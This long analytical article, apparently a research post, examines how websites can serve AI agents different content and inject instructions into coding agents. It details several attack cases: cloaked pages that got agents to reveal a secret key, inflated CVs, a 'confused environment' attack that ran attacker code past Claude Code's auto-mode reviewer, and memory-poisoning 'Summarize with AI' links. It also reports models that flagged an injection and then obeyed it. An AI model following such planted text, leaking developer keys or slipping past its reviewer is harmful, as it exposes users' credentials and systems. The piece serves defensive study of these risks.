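Separate versions for agents make it normal for the human view and the agent view to differ, so a difference alone is not the warning sign it would be if every site sent everyone the same text. On a site like TIME's, a program that only checks whether the two copies match will raise an alarm on every article. To be useful, it has to check whether the facts or requests differ, which is slower and more error-prone.

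Search specialists have made the same complaint. In Search Engine Land's *Cloudflare’s Markdown for Agents AI feature has SEOs on alert*, the consultant Jono Alderson argues that a version for machines forces every platform to decide which copy to believe. Fabrice Canel of Microsoft says the company's crawler would fetch both anyway to compare them, and that pages people don't see are often neglected or broken because nobody notices the mistakes. John Mueller of Google asks why a company that has to check the Markdown against the HTML wouldn't just use the HTML.

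Cloudflare's service can also make a hostile page look like an automatic conversion. The consultant David McSweeney showed that Cloudflare forwards the header requesting Markdown to the origin server. The server can use that header to recognise the agent and return different HTML, which Cloudflare then converts as usual. Search Engine Land reports that removing the header before it reaches the origin would stop servers from recognising agents this way.

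Agents could at least partly avoid the problem by requesting the ordinary HTML and converting it to Markdown themselves. Cloudflare acknowledges that this is already common, but objects that it wastes computation and may not present the content as its author intended. The model would still read far fewer tokens than if it were given the raw HTML, and the agent would no longer identify itself by asking for Markdown.

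## What do agents do when they are served a hostile version?

Two groups have published tests of AI agents on cloaked pages. In August 2025 Zychlinski served agents a page that asked for a secret key, and the agents revealed the key. Two months later SPLX served agents pages with false information about people, and the agents repeated it.

### The two tests

Zychlinski tested the attack on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in coding agent, using Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-5 Fast and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zychlinski thought that spelling out the command for printing the key made the request look even more dubious, but the attack worked with all three models.

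Zychlinski doesn't report how many times each model was tested, or whether Cursor asked the user to approve the command. The experiment shows that the attack can work on an ordinary coding tool, but if each model was tested only once, three successes out of three is weak evidence of how often it works. An attack with a 37% success rate would still succeed three times in a row about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

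SPLX's tests used altered content with no planted commands. For the first, it built a website for an invented designer, Zerphina Quortane. People saw a normal portfolio, while visitors whose User-Agent header named an AI service got a profile calling her a "Notorious Product Saboteur", with made-up project failures and ethical violations. OpenAI's Atlas browser and other AI tools repeated the hostile profile. SPLX criticizes ChatGPT and Perplexity for not flagging the inconsistency, but a tool that fetches only one version of a page can't tell that another version differs.

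In the second test, the one with the inflated CV, SPLX wrote a job posting, criteria for judging candidates and five CVs, each on its own page, and asked Atlas to score them. Only one candidate, Natalie Carter, had a separate page for agents. She scored 88 out of 100 and came first. When SPLX gave the same model the versions that people see, she scored 26 and came last. The other four candidates got 78, 38, 34 and 27 both times.

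This comparison is imperfect because Atlas fetched the first set of CVs from the web, while SPLX downloaded the second set and supplied the files. The four unchanged scores suggest that this difference didn't matter. However, SPLX reports only one ranking for each condition. A human recruiter who read the inflated CV would probably have moved Carter up the list too.

Both tests used models that are now old, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of either test with 2026 models. The recent evidence therefore comes mostly from experiments that did not cloak the hostile text.

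### What cloaking adds

Those experiments are still relevant, because a model can't detect from a page whether the server sent other visitors something else. If it would follow an instruction on a cloaked page, it should follow the same instruction on a page that everyone receives. Cloaking hides the text from people and scanners but does not itself make a model more likely to follow it. Neither Zychlinski nor SPLX compared a cloaked page with an uncloaked page containing the same text, so their results don't measure the effect of cloaking.

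Cloaking may still help an attacker indirectly, by giving them more freedom in how they write the injection. On a page that everyone receives, the attacker has to hide the injection from human readers, and a model that sees the page's code may recognise the hiding as suspicious. Human readers don't receive the cloaked version, so the attacker can put the request in an ordinary paragraph under an ordinary heading, as Zychlinski did. The attacker can also change the wording between visits and see which version obtains a key. Tests on uncloaked pages could therefore underestimate the success rate of a carefully written cloaked page, although nobody has measured the difference.

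### Obeying a page and believing it

The two tests produced different kinds of failure. Cursor carried out a request that came from the page, while Atlas accepted the page's false statements and reasoned from them correctly. A model that resisted prompt injection perfectly would still have put Carter first, because the user wanted it to treat her CV as information about her. To avoid the mistake, the model would have needed something to check the CV against, such as a former employer's records or the copy of the page that people see.

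Zychlinski's attack falls between the two. A developer who asks for code based on some documentation wants the agent to follow that documentation, and plenty of real APIs require a key. An agent could therefore hand over the key because it believed something false about the API, without deciding to take orders from a stranger. Simon Willison, a software developer who has written about prompt injection for years, describes a similar worry in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). His example is a third-party package whose setup instructions tell the agent to run a malicious helper program before the tests, which would look to the agent like any other setup step.

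A model that resists injections well might still refuse when a documentation page requires a secret before showing the rest of its text, because documentation has little reason to require one. But the model would have to judge whether handing over the secret made sense, since spotting a command in the text would not be enough.

### How often models obey text found on real pages

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models obey injections that site owners and others had already placed on the web. The researchers picked 100 different injections, each on its own page, from those found in a large crawl. They asked 13 models to summarize every page in each of four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. They read each answer to see whether the model followed the injection and whether it pointed the injection out.

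| What the model received | Followed the injection | Gave no usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with the HTML tags removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML, including comments and scripts | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response, including the headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |
| Snapshot of the page as the browser rendered it | 1.1% | 3.5% |

Models obeyed injected commands most often when they received the least HTML. Many of the commands were in places that a browser doesn't display, or in text that the page's styling made invisible. The HTML contains evidence that this text is hidden, such as comment markers or a font size close to zero. Removing the tags removes that evidence, so the command looks like the rest of the text.

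The low figures for HTML and raw responses are partly misleading. Some pages in these formats were too long for a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, so the model failed to answer and couldn't follow the injection. Khodayari and colleagues warn against counting such failures as resistance. The snapshots give a fairer comparison with plain text because they preserve much of the page's structure and caused few failures. Models still followed the injection in only 1.1% of these runs.

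This is a problem for coding agents, which often read pages as Markdown. The researchers didn't test Markdown, but it keeps headings and lists and drops styling, so hidden text that survives the conversion would look like part of the article. On a cloaked page, even the full HTML might not help, because the attacker doesn't need to hide anything in it. The plain-text figure is probably the better guide in both cases.

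On plain text, small open models followed the injection 8.0% of the time, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for medium models, large models and closed models such as OpenAI's GPT series. Closed models pointed out the injection most often, in 25.1% of runs, while small models did so in 4.8%.

In six cases, a model pointed out that an injected instruction was malicious but followed it anyway. One of these instructions was to switch to German. A user who saw such a warning might reasonably assume that the model had ignored the instruction.

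These percentages don't measure how often attackers could take over agents, because the models had no tools and the worst they could do was write a bad summary. Many of the injections on the web are also crude, asking for random numbers or a story, and nobody had tuned them against the models in the test. An attacker who wanted a developer's key would make more effort, but a finished agent may have protections that a bare model lacks.

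### What developers report about their own models

AI companies test their models against stronger attacks and publish some of the results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. Several of Anthropic's recent cards use a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that the benchmark contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, which involve coding, using tools and operating graphical interfaces. The figures below come from The Space Lab and from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

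| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |

With a single attempt, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. In a separate browsing test, they succeeded 3.7% of the time without extra safeguards and in none of 129 scenarios with the safeguards on. Anthropic describes the later Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on the external benchmark.

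Coding agents face somewhat different attacks. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed the system card for Fable 5, reports that adaptive attacks on the model in coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8. In an adaptive attack, the attacker sees what failed and revises the next attempt. This test allowed 200 attempts per scenario.

In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate depended heavily on how the attack arrived. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that the model failed on about 0.05% of the attacks that an automated tester typed directly into the chat. It failed more often when attacks came through tools and outside content, which is how a hostile web page would reach it. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the newer model responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to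 harmful requests, but refusing to help a user commit fraud is a different skill from ignoring instructions in a web page.

The figures for Google's models date from 2025 and are much worse. In a Google DeepMind test reported by SecurityWeek, an adaptive attack that hid instructions in email succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5, the generation that Zychlinski tested. In November 2025, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that attacks on models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 succeeded up to 92% of the time. These figures are too old to be a good guide to the Gemini models that people use now.

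Attack success rates from different tests can't be ranked against each other because the attacks and the number of attempts vary so much. Extra attempts greatly raise the success rate. In the same November 2025 benchmark, a very strong attack got past Claude Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. In a system card that Anthropic released in February 2026, according to VentureBeat, the success rate without safeguards was 17.8% for a single attempt. By the 200th attempt, it had risen to 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

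Attack attempts against Opus 4.5 were not independent of one another. If each had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts would be 1 − 0.953^100, or about 99%, but the actual figure was 63%. Some combinations of attack and task work repeatedly, while others hardly ever do.

A hostile website is well placed to exploit this because its owner gets an attempt with every agent that visits, even if each developer may send one only once, and can reuse whatever worked. At a success rate of 0.2% per visit, a thousand visits would yield two successes on average. An owner who has found one of the combinations that work repeatedly would succeed much more often.

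Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model resists an injection partly because the situation looks like a test, its score may overstate how well it would resist a hostile page that looks like ordinary documentation.

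### Zero successes in 720 attempts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of its coding agent that Anthropic commissioned from an outside firm, Trajectory Labs. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, kept them from Anthropic, and ran each one ten times. A successful attack would have done irreversible harm outside the test, for example by leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud. Claude Code ran in auto mode, where an automated check approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

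In the same scenarios, 42 of the 720 attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol (5.83%) succeeded. The model ran in OpenAI's Codex with a similar automatic reviewer. OpenAI released a new version of that reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the figure may already have been out of date.

A zero doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. Suppose each attempt has the same probability p of succeeding, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of seeing no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, because any higher rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. For 720 attempts:

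(1 − p)^720 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.4%

A common shortcut, the rule of three, gives nearly the same answer by dividing 3 by the number of attempts.

But these attempts were probably not independent. Each of the 72 scenarios was run ten times, and an attack that fails against a model once is likely to fail again. In the extreme case, where all ten runs of a scenario always have the same result, the test provides only 72 independent observations, and the upper bound rises tenfold to about 4%.

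The truth is probably somewhere in between. The correlation between runs of the same scenario, ρ, is 0 if the runs are independent and 1 if they always agree. The effective number of attempts is 720 / (1 + 9ρ), where 9 is one less than the number of runs per scenario. If ρ were 0.5, there would be about 131 effective attempts and the upper bound would be 2.3%. But ρ can't be estimated when no attempt succeeded. The total for GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't help, because its 42 successes could have come from as few as five scenarios or as many as 42. Testing three Claude models doesn't help either, because they all faced the same 72 scenarios.

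The test is also weaker evidence about auto mode than about the models. With permission checks switched off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. If this average covers the same three models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts. That left auto mode almost no successful attacks to prevent, and the difference between two successes and none could easily be chance. The reviewer in Codex had more to prevent, since 19.03% of the attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded without it.

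These bounds apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. Trajectory Labs tuned its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, then used them unchanged on the newer ones. This is a sensible way to treat several models equally, but a real attacker would keep adjusting the attack to the model they were targeting. The firm also built its own browser connection, so the test left out any safeguards in the browser extensions that Anthropic and OpenAI supply. Willison wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem, but wanted more independent confirmation.

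### An attack without a planted command

On 26 August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack that worked on Opus 5 in auto mode. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that it began with a request to summarise a web page and ended with the attacker's code running on the user's computer. Rehberger tested three variants five times each, and Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that they succeeded three, three and four times.

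With only five runs, three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, using the standard 95% interval. Rehberger calls the results "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive". Even 15% is far above the 4% allowed by the most cautious reading of the commissioned test, so small samples can't explain the gap between the two results.

The results differ because the two tests measured different things, so both can be correct. Trajectory Labs averaged over 72 scenarios prepared in advance, which, as Crosley points out, did not include Rehberger's attack. Rehberger developed one attack against this particular target, then measured how often it worked. An attacker who picks the best available method is closer to Rehberger's case than to a benchmark average, so for a user who may be singled out, Trajectory Labs' zero is reassuring only about attacks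 similar to the ones it tested.

In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) agreed with a reader on the programming forum Lobste.rs that the attack was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed a malicious instruction from the site. He called it a "confused environment attack". The site arranged what the agent would find so that a series of reasonable steps had a harmful result. As with the inflated CV, training a model to ignore commands in web pages would not have been enough. Auto mode didn't stop the attack either, because each action it judged looked acceptable. Anthropic told Rehberger that the behaviour was working as designed and, in his paraphrase, that auto mode is a convenience feature and "not a security guarantee".

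Unlike the models that warned about an injection and then followed it, the agent in a few of Rehberger's runs noticed that something was wrong and tried to stop the malicious program, but auto mode blocked the command.

Planted commands can still work on coding agents as well. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes a test in which Claude Code and Codex were asked to check whether a software library was secure. Instructions spread through the library's source code led both agents to run an attacker's code, even though they used 2026 models and had the automatic reviewers switched on.

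## What goes wrong when a person asks a coding agent to summarise a page?

Rehberger's attack on Claude Code began with a request to summarise a web page. Such a request is riskier than it sounds. The agent keeps all its tools while it works, so it can usually read files and run commands even though the user asked only for text. It may also receive a different page from the one the user looked at.

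### From the person's copy to the agent's

Suppose a developer skims a page about a software library, sees nothing odd, and pastes the address into a coding agent to ask for a summary. The agent receives only the address, not the text the developer read, so it sends its own request to the server. The server can send back different text, which the developer has in effect approved without seeing it.

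This second request is easy to recognise when it comes from Claude Code. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's WebFetch tool sends a User-Agent header beginning with "Claude-User" and an Accept header that prefers Markdown. *The Rise of Claude Code Web Agents* (Kaufman, 2026) reports on traffic recorded by Siteline, a company that tracks AI agents' visits to business websites. It says that Claude Code got its own user agent in late March 2026, and that 64% of its visits went to documentation, compared with 23% for ChatGPT's fetcher. A site can therefore use this name to guess that the visitor is working for a programmer.

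The request also comes from the developer's own machine, as *Inspecting Claude Code’s Network Traffic with Linux Namespaces and MITM Proxying* explains, so the site sees the developer's network address. If a browser at that address opened the same page a minute earlier, that suggests a person has already checked it. The server could send the hostile text only to agents that arrive after such a visit and send the harmless page to other agents.

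Sometimes a coding agent requests pages that no person visits. Kaufman found that Claude Code often requests files such as agent-install.txt, which hold instructions for machines. It also guesses addresses like /docs/api, and nearly 30% of its documentation requests were for pages that didn't exist.

### How coding agents fetch a page

In Claude Code, the main model, which has access to the developer's tools, usually doesn't read the page itself. According to a September 2026 version of Anthropic's *Tools reference*, the main model gives WebFetch an address and a question. WebFetch downloads the page, converts HTML to Markdown, cuts long pages to a fixed length, and passes the result to a small, fast model, which answers the question. The main model normally receives only that answer.

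In recent versions, when users sign in with a claude.ai account, a subagent (a helper with its own context) fetches and reads the page. By default, it runs on a model from Haiku, Anthropic's line of small models. If the server replies in Markdown, which the Accept header lists as an accepted format, the page needs no conversion, so the site can control the exact text the model reads.

Shilkov (2025), in *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools*, watched an earlier version run and guessed that the separate reader was partly a defence, because an attacker would have to fool the small model and then fool the main model through the small model's paraphrase. He called this a solid first barrier, but not bulletproof. The prompt he recorded told the small model to answer only from the page's content and to keep quotations under a fixed length, but did not tell it to ignore instructions in the page. Anthropic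 may have changed the prompt since then.

A separate model that reads pages for the main model should be better at stopping crude commands than plausible ones. If the main model's query is how to authenticate with an API, and the page requires a secret key first, as in the JFrog experiment, a faithful answer will include that step. The main model then gets the step without the rest of the page, which might have contained signs that something was wrong.

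The main model can also bypass the reader. Outside the sandbox, Claude Code can download a page with curl or wget if it has permission to run shell commands. Anthropic suggests curl when an answer left something out and the user wants the unprocessed page. A developer who distrusts a summary and asks for the full text may therefore put the site's text straight into the main model's context.

OpenAI's Codex reduces the risk in another way. By default, its web search uses an index that OpenAI maintains and doesn't fetch live pages, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The site therefore can't see the developer's request or choose a page for that developer. But the site may have recognised the crawler that filled the index, and OpenAI still tells users to treat the results as untrusted. Codex searches the live web if the user asks it to or runs it with full access to the machine.

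OpenAI added a middle option in June 2026. According to *Indexed Web Search* (Vaughan, 2026), it lets Codex send live search queries but open only pages that OpenAI's server has approved. Search snippets can still contain injections. Vaughan also describes the cached pages as sanitised, whereas OpenAI claims only that the cache reduces exposure. OpenAI restricts Codex to cached web content for its own staff.

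### Why the summary looks normal

The agent summarises the copy of the page that the server sent it. If the server added a hostile instruction to the real article, an accurate summary of the article will look normal to the developer. By the time the developer reads it, the agent may already have followed the instruction.

If the server gave the agent false facts, the summary may repeat them. A developer who remembered the original page would notice, but people often ask for a summary because they haven't read the page closely.

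Asking the agent follow-up questions has limited value. Anthropic warns that when WebFetch reports that a page doesn't mention something, this may only mean that the main model's query didn't cover it. The developer could have the agent check whether the page contains instructions for AI, but even an accurate answer would describe only the agent's copy and wouldn't show whether people get the same one. If the model has followed an injected instruction, its answer may also be untruthful.

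A developer can't tell from Claude Code's own records whether a site sent the agent different text. In the terminal, pressing Ctrl+O shows the question and the answer, but not the page. When the subagent reads the page, the line reporting what it received shows only a size, such as 87 bytes. WebFetch also stores each response for 15 minutes by default, so a developer who immediately asks it to check again will probably get an answer based on the same text.

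### Which hidden text gets through

Even without cloaking, the agent can read text that the developer didn't see. *Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) tested this with a fake council page about bin collections. The page priced an annual subscription at £52 and contained six instructions for AI assistants, five of them invisible to people and one in an ordinary visible note. The instructions were to write a file, run a command, create a task, email configuration files to an outside address, start another agent and tell Saxton that the subscription was free.

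Four of the six reached the model as ordinary page text. The extraction software kept all text between the page's tags and ignored the styling that hid some of it. It dropped the HTML comment and the image description because neither counts as text between tags.

Saxton asked about the bins in three ways: from a phone, through a run set up like a scheduled job, and through a research agent that could run commands and send email. Each time, the model gave the correct price, listed the four instructions as untrusted and didn't follow them. Saxton then checked for new files, tasks, emails and agents, and found none.

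The test is better evidence about extraction than about resistance, because three runs are too few to show how often the model would fail. The instructions were also easy to spot, since a request for configuration files is out of place on a page about bins. Saxton doesn't rely on the result and expects the next page to use different wording.

The table compares this extraction with other ways of passing on the same page. Only the second column comes from Saxton's test, and the rest follows from how browsers and file formats work.

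| Where the instruction was | Reached the model in Saxton's test | Selected and copied as plain text | Saved HTML file | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML comment | No | No | Yes | No |
| Block that the page's styling tells the browser not to display | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| White text on a white background | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Description attached to an image | No | No | Yes | No |
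| One-pixel element | Yes | Usually | Yes | No |
| Visible note | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Copying the text by hand

If a developer copies text from the browser and pastes it into the agent, the agent never requests the page itself, so the site can't detect the agent and send it a different version. But the pasted text may still differ from what the developer saw.

Browsers offer two ways to read a page's text. MDN's *Node* page explains that textContent returns the text of every element, while innerText takes styling into account and leaves out hidden elements. MDN's *HTMLElement* page describes innerText as close to what a user would get by highlighting and copying. White text on a white background does not count as hidden, because the browser still draws it, and a selection that runs across it will include it.

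The site can also change what goes onto the clipboard. When a person copies something, the browser sends the page's scripts a copy event. *Clipboard API and events* (2023), a draft from the web standards body W3C, describes how a script can respond by supplying its own text and cancelling the normal copy. In the draft's example, the clipboard ends up containing "Hello, world!" whatever the person selected. MDN's *Element* page has a live demonstration that changes the copied text to capitals, and notes that browsers have widely supported the event since July 2015.

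One copied item can contain several versions, such as plain text and formatted HTML, and a script can put different text in each. A developer who checks the clipboard by pasting it into a word processor may see the formatted version, whereas a coding agent in a terminal takes the plain text.

A script on the page can detect that someone has copied text but not where they will paste it. A site that altered copied text to target agents would therefore have to alter it for people too, and somebody might notice. The developer can also read the pasted text before sending it to the agent, which they can't do with a page that the agent fetches.

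### Copying with a button

Many documentation sites have a button for copying a page into an AI tool. *AI for developers and documentation readers*, from the content management software company Strapi, describes a "Copy Markdown" button that fetches a separate Markdown version of the page instead of copying the text on the screen. Mintlify, which hosts documentation for other companies, offers a similar menu.

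Clicking a button that copies a page as Markdown for AI resembles copying by hand, but the site chooses all of the text. The site doesn't need to detect an agent, because the click shows that the text is going to an AI. On an honest site, the button is convenient and usually gives tidier text than a manual copy, but the developer would have to read the Markdown to find out what a hostile site had put in it.

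Honest sites already put instructions for agents in these versions. Langfuse (2025), a company that makes tools for monitoring AI applications, includes a block headed "Agent Instructions" in a Markdown page on its site. In it, Langfuse tells agents to query the documentation instead of guessing, and gives them a curl command that sends a question to its server. The Markdown version of Anthropic's tools page opens with an instruction to fetch an index of the documentation before exploring further, which the ordinary web page doesn't include.

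Neither instruction is hostile, and both may help an agent find the right page. But they make it normal for documentation to include instructions for agents to run a command or open another address. An attacker could imitate Langfuse's block and ask the agent to include the contents of a settings file in its question. The agent would have to reject that particular request, since it couldn't treat every instruction in documentation as an attack.

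### Links that come with a prompt

Some sites also write the user's request. A "Summarize with AI" button may be a link to an AI assistant, with a prompt included in the address. Microsoft (2026) reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found about 50 prompts, from 31 companies in 14 industries, that asked for more than a summary. A typical prompt asked the assistant to summarise an article and remember the company as a trusted source.

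The added request targets the assistant's memory, which stores facts and preferences between conversations. If the assistant complied, it might favour the company weeks later, when the user had forgotten the link. Some prompts contained full marketing copy. Microsoft attributed every case to a real business, including a security vendor, and none to hackers or scammers. Freely available software for making such buttons, such as CiteMET, helps explain why so many companies did this. Its promoters call the technique an "SEO growth hack for LLMs".

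Microsoft counted attempts but didn't report how many succeeded. It says success varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. Microsoft also doesn't give a total number of "Summarize with AI" buttons, so its collection doesn't show what share of them contain an extra request.

These prompts have an advantage over text planted in a page because the assistant receives them as the user's own message. A model trained to put its user's instructions above those in a web page therefore has no obvious reason to distrust them. If the prompt also tells the assistant to open the company's page, the company may be able to choose the page text as well as the prompt.

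Microsoft's examples involved chat assistants, but similar links can lead to coding agents. For example, Mintlify's menu can open a page in a conversation with Devin. A hostile site could write a link containing a prompt to summarise the page and then run a command. The attack's success would depend on whether the agent waited for the user to approve the prompt and whether the user read all of it.

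### Saved files and screenshots

A developer can also save the page from the browser and give the agent the file. This keeps the copy the server sent to a person, so the site can't swap it when the agent reads it. A saved HTML file also contains nearly everything the browser hid, including comments. It includes the code that hid the text, which may help a model notice that text, as Khodayari and colleagues' tests suggested. A developer who downloads the file with curl instead loses the main benefit, because the server may treat curl as an agent.

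A screenshot comes closest to giving the agent what the person saw. Claude Code passes images to the model as pictures, according to Anthropic, so HTML comments, hidden blocks and white text on a white background don't get through. Text that is only slightly different in colour from its background might get through, if the model can see a contrast that the person missed. Claude Code sometimes shrinks or compresses large images, which could remove faint text but could also make small print unreadable. Long pages need several screenshots, and the model may misread a character in a piece of code. A screenshot has these advantages only if the person takes it, because an agent that takes one in its own browser has to visit the site, which could then show it different text.

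| How the page reaches the agent | Who chose the text | Does hidden text survive? | Can the site tell that an agent is involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted address | The site, when the agent requests the page | Often | Usually, if the agent makes a live request |
| Selected and copied text | The person, unless a script replaces it | Some of it | No, but a script can tell that someone copied text |
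| "Copy for AI" button | The site | Whatever the site includes | Yes, from the click |
| Link with a prompt | The site writes the prompt and may choose the page too | Often, if the agent opens the page | Yes, because the site made the link for one |
| Saved HTML file | The site, when it answered the browser | Nearly all of it | No |
| Screenshot taken by the person | The site, though the person picks the part to show | Almost none | No |

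### What a coding agent can reach

A chatbot that follows a hostile instruction may give a bad answer or store a false memory. A coding agent may also be able to read the developer's keys and send them elsewhere. The commands it runs normally inherit the environment variables of the terminal where the developer started it, including any keys stored there. Projects also often keep keys in a settings file. Claude Code can read files in the project folder without approval, even in Manual mode, which requires approval for many actions.

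Many developers stay logged in to command-line tools for code hosting and cloud services. An agent that can run these tools acts with the developer's permissions, so it might publish private code or delete a server without seeing a password.

OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives an example of an attack that requires little writing. A developer asks Codex to fix a problem described on the code-hosting site GitHub. According to the description, a short script causes an error, and the reader should run it and report the output. The script sends the project's latest change, including the message describing it, to an outside server. An attacker could steal a key the same way.

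Fetching a page can also leak data, since the agent can put a secret in the address it requests. For this reason, Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, which companies use to build their own agents, can open only addresses that came from the user or from earlier search and fetch results. Claude Code doesn't seem to have this restriction, since Kaufman saw it guess documentation addresses. In auto mode, an automated check reviews each fetch and can block it.

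The same request for a summary can be harmless in one session and damaging in another, because an agent's access depends on the product and its settings. For example, the commands that Codex runs have no network access by default, and in its cloud version OpenAI removes stored secrets before the agent starts work.

### Is the user just careless?

It is hard to blame the developer for not checking the page before pasting its address, because no check would clearly have helped. They can read the page, inspect its source code or run a scanner on it, but each time they would see the copy sent to their browser, which may differ from the copy the agent gets. In Manual mode, Claude Code may ask for permission to fetch from the site, but the developer chose that site and has just seen a harmless page there. In auto mode, the default in the terminal, it usually doesn't ask.

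The objection is fairer when the person can see the text before the agent gets it. They can reread what they have pasted, or open the Markdown version before copying it. Microsoft advises people to hover over links to AI assistants, because the address contains the prompt. But the unwanted part of the prompt may come at the end of a long address, after an ordinary request for a summary.

Developers have some responsibility for what else the agent can reach. Someone who asks for a summary of an unfamiliar page in a session that has credentials for a company's live systems is taking an unnecessary risk. They could give the address to a chatbot with no access to their machine or accounts. The summary might still be false, but the site couldn't steal the credentials through the chatbot.

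## How common is this on the open web?

Several groups have measured how many web pages carry instructions for AI systems, but nobody seems to have published a measurement of how many pages show those instructions only to AI systems. Both figures would help in judging how likely an agent is to meet a hostile page.

### A search through 1.2 billion addresses

Khodayari and colleagues made the largest count, which also supplied the injections for their tests on 13 models. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (named servers such as docs.example.com).

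Running a language model over that much text would have cost too much, so the researchers searched for set phrases. They collected phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" from earlier research and security reports, then added variants by swapping in synonyms, for a total of 3,963. The search produced 27,860 matches, but many were harmless because tutorials and news stories about prompt injection quote the same phrases. Two reviewers grouped near-identical matches, checked the groups, and went through the unresolved cases one by one. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts.

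This is about one host in 87,000, or one address in roughly 124,000. Counting pages can overstate how many site owners add injections, because an injection in a site's template appears on every page. One injection, a request for a story, appeared on 1,463 pages across two hosts. Rates were lower among the 10,000 most popular domains, so an agent that mostly visits well-known sites should encounter fewer injections than the average suggests.

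The researchers call their count a lower bound. A phrase search misses injections that are encoded, written in another language or worded in an unfamiliar way. It would probably have missed Zychlinski's page, where the request for a key was worded like ordinary documentation. The search method also affects one of the study's main findings, that 99% of the injections were attempts to replace the model's task outright, because a search for "ignore previous instructions" is likely to find mostly injections of that kind.

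### What the instructions ask for

To study the aims of injections, the team added 3,312 more from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, for a total of 15,387. The extra cases came from targeted searches, so they don't affect the estimate of how common injections are. One injection can have several aims, so the rows below add up to more than the total.

| Aim | How the researchers class it | Injections | Hosts |
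|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or spoil its output | Offensive | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Promote a product, page or person | Offensive | 1,521 | 139 |
| Obtain data | Offensive | 13 | 10 |
| Stop the reuse of content or personal information | Defensive | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose AI bots | Defensive | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the task for no clear purpose | Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |

Attacks and defences are hard to tell apart. The most common injection is an instruction to return random numbers, which counts as disruption. But site operators wrote 78% of all injections, and someone who puts that instruction on their own site may only want to spoil the text for scrapers. One example in the study combines the request for random numbers with legal terms against AI training.

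Only 13 of the 15,387 injections, less than 0.1%, were attempts to obtain data. Nine were requests for the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, and four were requests for secrets. One was a request for a copy of the model's prompt data by email, along with a limerick about cheese. The injections were found by a phrase search, and an attacker who wanted a developer's key would have good reason to avoid those phrases, so the count may not show how often competent attackers try to steal data.

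According to the study, about 87% of these instructions were invisible to people. About 70% were in places that a browser never displays, such as response headers, comments and metadata. The other 4,608 were in ordinary page elements. When the researchers opened those pages in a browser in January 2026, styling hid 2,703 of the instructions, and only 236 were visible.

Another 1,583 were no longer on the page. The researchers note that the owner might have removed the text, or the site might have sent their automated browser something different. They reloaded the pages in a browser with a visible window and checked by hand, but don't give separate counts for the two explanations.

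### Is it growing?

In April 2026, Google reported the results of its own search of Common Crawl. It searched for known phrases, used its Gemini model to check whether each match was out of place in its document, and had people review the results. Most of what it found was pranks, search promotion, attempts to keep AI agents away, or guidance for AI summaries that Google considered benign. A few injections tried to steal data or delete files, but these looked like experiments by individual site owners. Google didn't see many advanced attacks.

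Google reports that the number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it doesn't give the counts, so the figure is hard to interpret. A rise from 50 cases to 66 could easily be chance, since random variation in the difference would be around 11 (√(50 + 66) ≈ 10.8). A rise from 500 to 660 would be much too large to be chance, although a single site with an injection in its template could still account for it. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated.

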